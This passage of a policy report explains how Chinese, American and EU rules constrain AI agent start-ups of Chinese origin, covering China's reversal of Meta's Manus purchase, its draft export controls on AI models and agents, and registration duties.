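| What it sells in the EU | Main duties in December 2026 | Later duties |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging agent on an unmodified model | Tell users that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious; mark generated text in a machine-readable way | None specific to the product |
| The same agent on a lightly fine-tuned model | The same | None specific to the product |
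| Agent that ranks job applicants | The same | Full high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Agent on a model it retrained with more than a third of the original computing power | The same, plus a model provider's duties | Depend on the agent's purpose |

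## China's claim over the same companies

The EU AI Act can apply to the Singapore company because it has customers in Europe. The Chinese government claims authority over some companies abroad because their engineers first developed the technology in China. In April 2026 it used this claim to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. In October it proposed export controls on AI agents, which American export rules mostly do not cover.

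### How the Manus sale came apart

Manus launched its agent in March 2025, moved its team to Singapore a few months later and closed most of its Chinese operations. By December it had $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Meta acquired it on 29 December for about $2 billion.

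In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. On 25 March Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, met officials of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, in Beijing. The authorities then barred both men from leaving the country, according to an opinion article in Asia Times. The NDRC prohibited the acquisition on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it.

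Meta and Manus took months to separate. At the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus kept developing its product during this time and released connections to the shopping platform Shopify and the web-traffic service Similarweb.

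Unwinding the deal also required someone to buy Manus back. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders first sought about $1 billion from outside investors. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) named HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent as participants in a $2 billion buyback. The final terms do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how much of its money Meta recovered.

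In August Manus told its users that it would be independent again. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the company planned to delete the data some users had generated since the day of the acquisition. Those users could make a backup on 23 August and restore it two days later, but had no access to their accounts in between.

Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. The reversal therefore seems complete in ownership and operations. But Meta had owned Manus for about five months before it cut the connection between their systems, and no order can remove what Meta's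 engineers learned in that time.

### Jurisdiction by origin

The NDRC acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. The Measures cover foreign investment in "important information technology" and other sensitive fields, but do not list particular technologies. A review can take up to 150 working days, or about seven months.

According to Morgan Lewis, the NDRC looked beyond Manus's companies in the Cayman Islands and Singapore to the start-up's links with China. It considered where Manus had developed its technology, where the engineers had built up their expertise, and how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company.

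Export controls would have been a more obvious tool, but China's catalogue of controlled technologies had no entry for large language models or AI agents. The closest entry, added in 2020, was meant for personalised recommendation algorithms. The security review also let the NDRC reverse a completed deal, which export controls did not.

A law on foreign investment normally requires a domestic business for foreigners to invest in. Morgan Lewis reports that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese entity, so the NDRC was interpreting the idea of a domestic business very broadly. CFIUS could not do the same, because it needs a "U.S. business", and a company whose staff and assets have all left the United States is no longer one.

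American export law similarly covers goods, software and technology of US origin anywhere in the world. In the Manus case, however, the NDRC applied the idea of national origin to the sale of a whole company and counted the engineers' experience as part of what China had produced.

The American investment rules depend much more on a company's present circumstances. Part 850 treats a company as Chinese based on where it is incorporated, headquartered or managed, or who owns it. The Treasury's October proposal would add where its main activities are. A company can change all of these, but not where its engineers wrote the first version of its code. China's claim should weaken as a company replaces that code and hires people elsewhere, but the NDRC has not said when the claim ends.

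Such a claim is easier to make than to enforce. Morgan Lewis thinks enforcement depends on what the parties still have in China, such as the buyer's suppliers and revenue, the founders' families, or the company's remaining staff and customers. In the Manus case, the authorities could prevent two founders from leaving China. They would have had less power over founders with no ties to China and a buyer with no business there.

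The law firm also expects the two governments' claims to reinforce each other. If China can undo the sale of a Singapore company, American officials may conclude that the company never really left China. That conclusion could influence which deals they investigate, but Part 850 gives it little support, because being subject to a Chinese security review is not one of the grounds for counting a company as Chinese. The Treasury's proposal may support it better, since it would count a company as Chinese if a Chinese government body can direct its management by contract "or otherwise", although the power to forbid one sale is much narrower than the power to direct a company's management.

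Minority investors may also face Chinese review. The Measures can cover an investment that gives a foreigner "material influence" over a company's staff, finances, technology or operations. An American fund with a small stake and a veto over important decisions might meet that test, but unlike Meta it would have little control over how the company responded to an order.

### Rules on American buyers and American money

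China also tightened its outbound investment rules after the Manus order. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*, which draws on Reuters reporting, says they turn the Manus decision into a general approach. Regulators can intervene in a deal because of Chinese technology, intellectual property or key staff, even if the company is incorporated elsewhere. If that is right, the NDRC will no longer have to rely on a law about foreign investment to stop similar sales.

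The government has also restricted who may invest in leading AI companies. It reportedly told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American capital unless they first got clearance. InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch and Bloomberg, reports that ByteDance would also need approval, and that researchers and executives at private AI firms need official permission to travel abroad.

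These instructions resemble BIS's is-informed letters. The government can send them quickly to the companies it chooses, but a small start-up has no published text it can check to see whether it might be next. A company like StepFun would also now face restrictions from both the United States and China. Under the Treasury's proposal, an American fund could not buy its shares, and under the reported instructions, StepFun could not accept the money without Beijing's consent.

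### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China began to fill the gap in its export catalogue. Its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies (Announcement No. 48, 商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

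The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted technologies, which they may export only with a licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026), gives an AI example of each. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities.

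The draft thresholds for model weights are 10²⁶ training operations or 2 trillion parameters. Performance relative to other models also seems to matter, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as "top-ranked". BIS's rescinded control on weights and California's SB 53 also use the 10²⁶ figure. Kimi K2 took about a thirtieth of that to train, and a downstream start-up that fine-tunes a model would add very little compute.

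The draft's coverage of agents matters more for such a company, because it treats agent architectures as controlled technology in their own right. A start-up could therefore own something on the list without having trained any model. American export rules have no equivalent. Most agent software is probably EAR99, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did not control the software that its customers had built.

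It is less certain how many agents the final catalogue will cover. The Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds and that the controls do not cover products made with them, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft also excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Much of what goes into a typical scaffold is public, so the controls may well not cover a packaging agent assembled from open-source parts. They are more likely to cover a new method that lets agents plan much longer tasks and that its developer has kept secret.

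The spokesperson's central test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The results depend on how a company offers its AI abroad:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted large model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access by API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
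| Installs the model locally for a customer abroad | Export; needs a licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Export; qualifies for an automatic licence |

As the first row shows, Chinese law does not treat using a model over the internet as a transfer of technology. American lawyers were still arguing about the same question after the June order. A start-up in Beijing can therefore sell subscriptions in Chicago without a Chinese export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also notes the exclusion of API access. The exclusion protects the sales of Chinese model companies while keeping their technology in China.

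### The duty to register

Companies do not have to wait for the final catalogue to have duties. Since 16 October anyone who exports a technology in the draft must first register the export on a Ministry of Commerce website. This applies in four situations:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
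- The owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign entity.
- The ministry specifically tells a company to register.

The exporter has to identify itself and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October, so a company could not avoid it by having signed a contract in September.

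Registration is weaker than a licence because the announcement does not require the exporter to wait for approval. But the ministry learns about a deal before it happens, whereas an American investor who files a notice under Part 850 may do so up to 30 days after completion. The ministry could therefore ask the NDRC for a security review before the deal goes ahead.

A sale like Manus's could fall under the rule on foreign control if the company still had the technology in China. If it had moved all of it to Singapore before October 2026, the export rule would be harder to apply because the transfer would already have happened. Judging by the Manus order, the security review could still apply after such a move. The new catalogue is therefore better suited to stopping technology before it leaves China.

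China's stated reasons overlap with American ones. The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to keep tools for cyberattacks away from hostile groups and to keep AI under human control. It points out that other major economies also control such exports, and denies that the measure targets any country. AsiaOne describes the measure as part of the competition with Washington. Both accounts can be true. Controls on malware generators are easy to justify as safety measures, but a control that depends on how highly a model ranks looks more like an attempt to protect a national lead.

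Morgan Lewis suggests other reasons for the Manus order. China does not want companies to take the results of publicly funded research and training abroad for somebody else's exclusive use. A successful sale would also have given other founders a method to copy. The American government worries that its investors' money and expertise might add to a rival's military and surveillance capabilities. These aims are compatible, so both governments can restrict the same start-up at the same time.

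### What both sets of rules do to one company

For the Singapore company, much depends on a fact that most of the American rules ignore, namely where it built its first agent.

| The company's history | Chinese rules | American investment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Built the agent in Singapore from the start | Weak claim, based mainly on where the founders gained their experience | Counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens own half |
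| Built it in Beijing, then moved everyone to Singapore | NDRC could block a sale to a foreign buyer | The same ownership test; moving does not change it |
| Half the engineers still work in Beijing | The same, and exports of listed technology from Beijing need registration | The same, and the proposal could place the company's main activities in China |
| Half the engineers work in California and nobody works in China | Depends on where the original code came from | The same ownership test; CFIUS could review a foreign purchase of the California office |

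Suppose the company began in Beijing, moved to Singapore in 2025, and now gets an offer from an American software firm. Part 850's exception for full buyouts might allow the deal. The parties would still have to consider a filing in Beijing and perhaps wait seven months for an answer. If they closed without one, the NDRC could order them to reverse the sale. The agent's users might lose access for days, as some of Manus's did.

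A Beijing office creates a more everyday problem. If a Chinese subsidiary owns the code that its engineers write and licenses it to the parent in Singapore, the subsidiary must register this licence for use abroad if the technology is on the draft list. If the parent owns the code from the moment the engineers write it, it is less clear whether anything must be registered. An engineer who uploads a correction to a shared folder does not clearly transfer ownership or grant a licence, although the contract that gives the parent ownership might do so.

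A start-up that addresses one government's concerns can worsen the other's. Morgan Lewis describes three kinds of clauses that American investors put in their contracts with start-ups of Chinese origin. A start-up may have to move its key people abroad, stop serving China or, if a regulator takes action against it, buy back the investor's shares. To stop serving China, a company might block Chinese internet addresses, remove its Chinese-language interface and stop accepting Chinese payment services. Each step helps show American officials that the company has left China, but Chinese officials may treat it as evidence that the company planned to take the technology away.

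The opposite strategy is to keep the core of the business in China. Asia Times gives the example of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which expanded through Singapore and is building AI capacity in Malaysia, while its main operations, data and staff remain tied to China. Beijing has largely tolerated this. A forty-person company that depends on Claude could not easily copy this strategy, because Anthropic does not allow staff in China to use its models. The company would probably have to switch to a Chinese model and look for investors outside the United States.

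Morgan Lewis recommends less conspicuous arrangements, such as licensing the technology instead of selling the company, or making an investment conditional on regulators' consent. Since October, however, a licence for technology in China may itself require registration. An investor could ask Beijing for a review in advance. The COINS Act tells the US Treasury to set up a procedure for advisory opinions, but the Treasury had not done so when Morgan Lewis wrote in May 2026.

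### How founders and investors have responded

Before the order, start-ups with Chinese founders had a well-known strategy of moving to Singapore, which critics call "Singapore washing". The move could give a start-up easier access to foreign customers, capital and American models, and it might eventually sell itself to an American company. Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) argues that venture funds have now lost one of their best ways to profit from such companies. Some small sales may still go through, but the most successful start-ups are the most likely to attract a review.

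Some companies seem to be changing course. The Next Web reports that Moonshot, StepFun and others are considering moving their legal home from offshore companies back to mainland China, partly because a listing there looks like a clearer way to raise money. It also reports that the parties to several unnamed acquisitions are restructuring or abandoning them. Manus itself considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, with a possible Hong Kong listing.

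Manus survived the loss of its sale to Meta. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, values it at about twice what Meta had agreed to pay, though the company has not confirmed the figure. Manus plans to hire in China and abroad. Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, calls its attempt to find opportunities beyond China a failure, which seems too harsh for a company that still serves millions of users worldwide. But Manus was famous and had a large income before the order, and a start-up with forty employees and a few hundred subscribers could not count on Tencent to rescue it.

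Singapore also has to decide how to treat these companies. Asia Times suggests that countries in its position may need to review cross-border AI deals themselves for compliance with both American and Chinese rules. Such reviews would reassure both governments but take away some of the freedom that made Singapore attractive.

Semafor proposes that the United States use the Manus order to recruit China's best entrepreneurs, by presenting itself as the place where they can innovate without fear. Chinese travel restrictions would make it harder to recruit people who already work at leading AI companies. The approach might work better with students and engineers who have not yet founded anything, because China has much less to claim if a founder leaves before writing any code.
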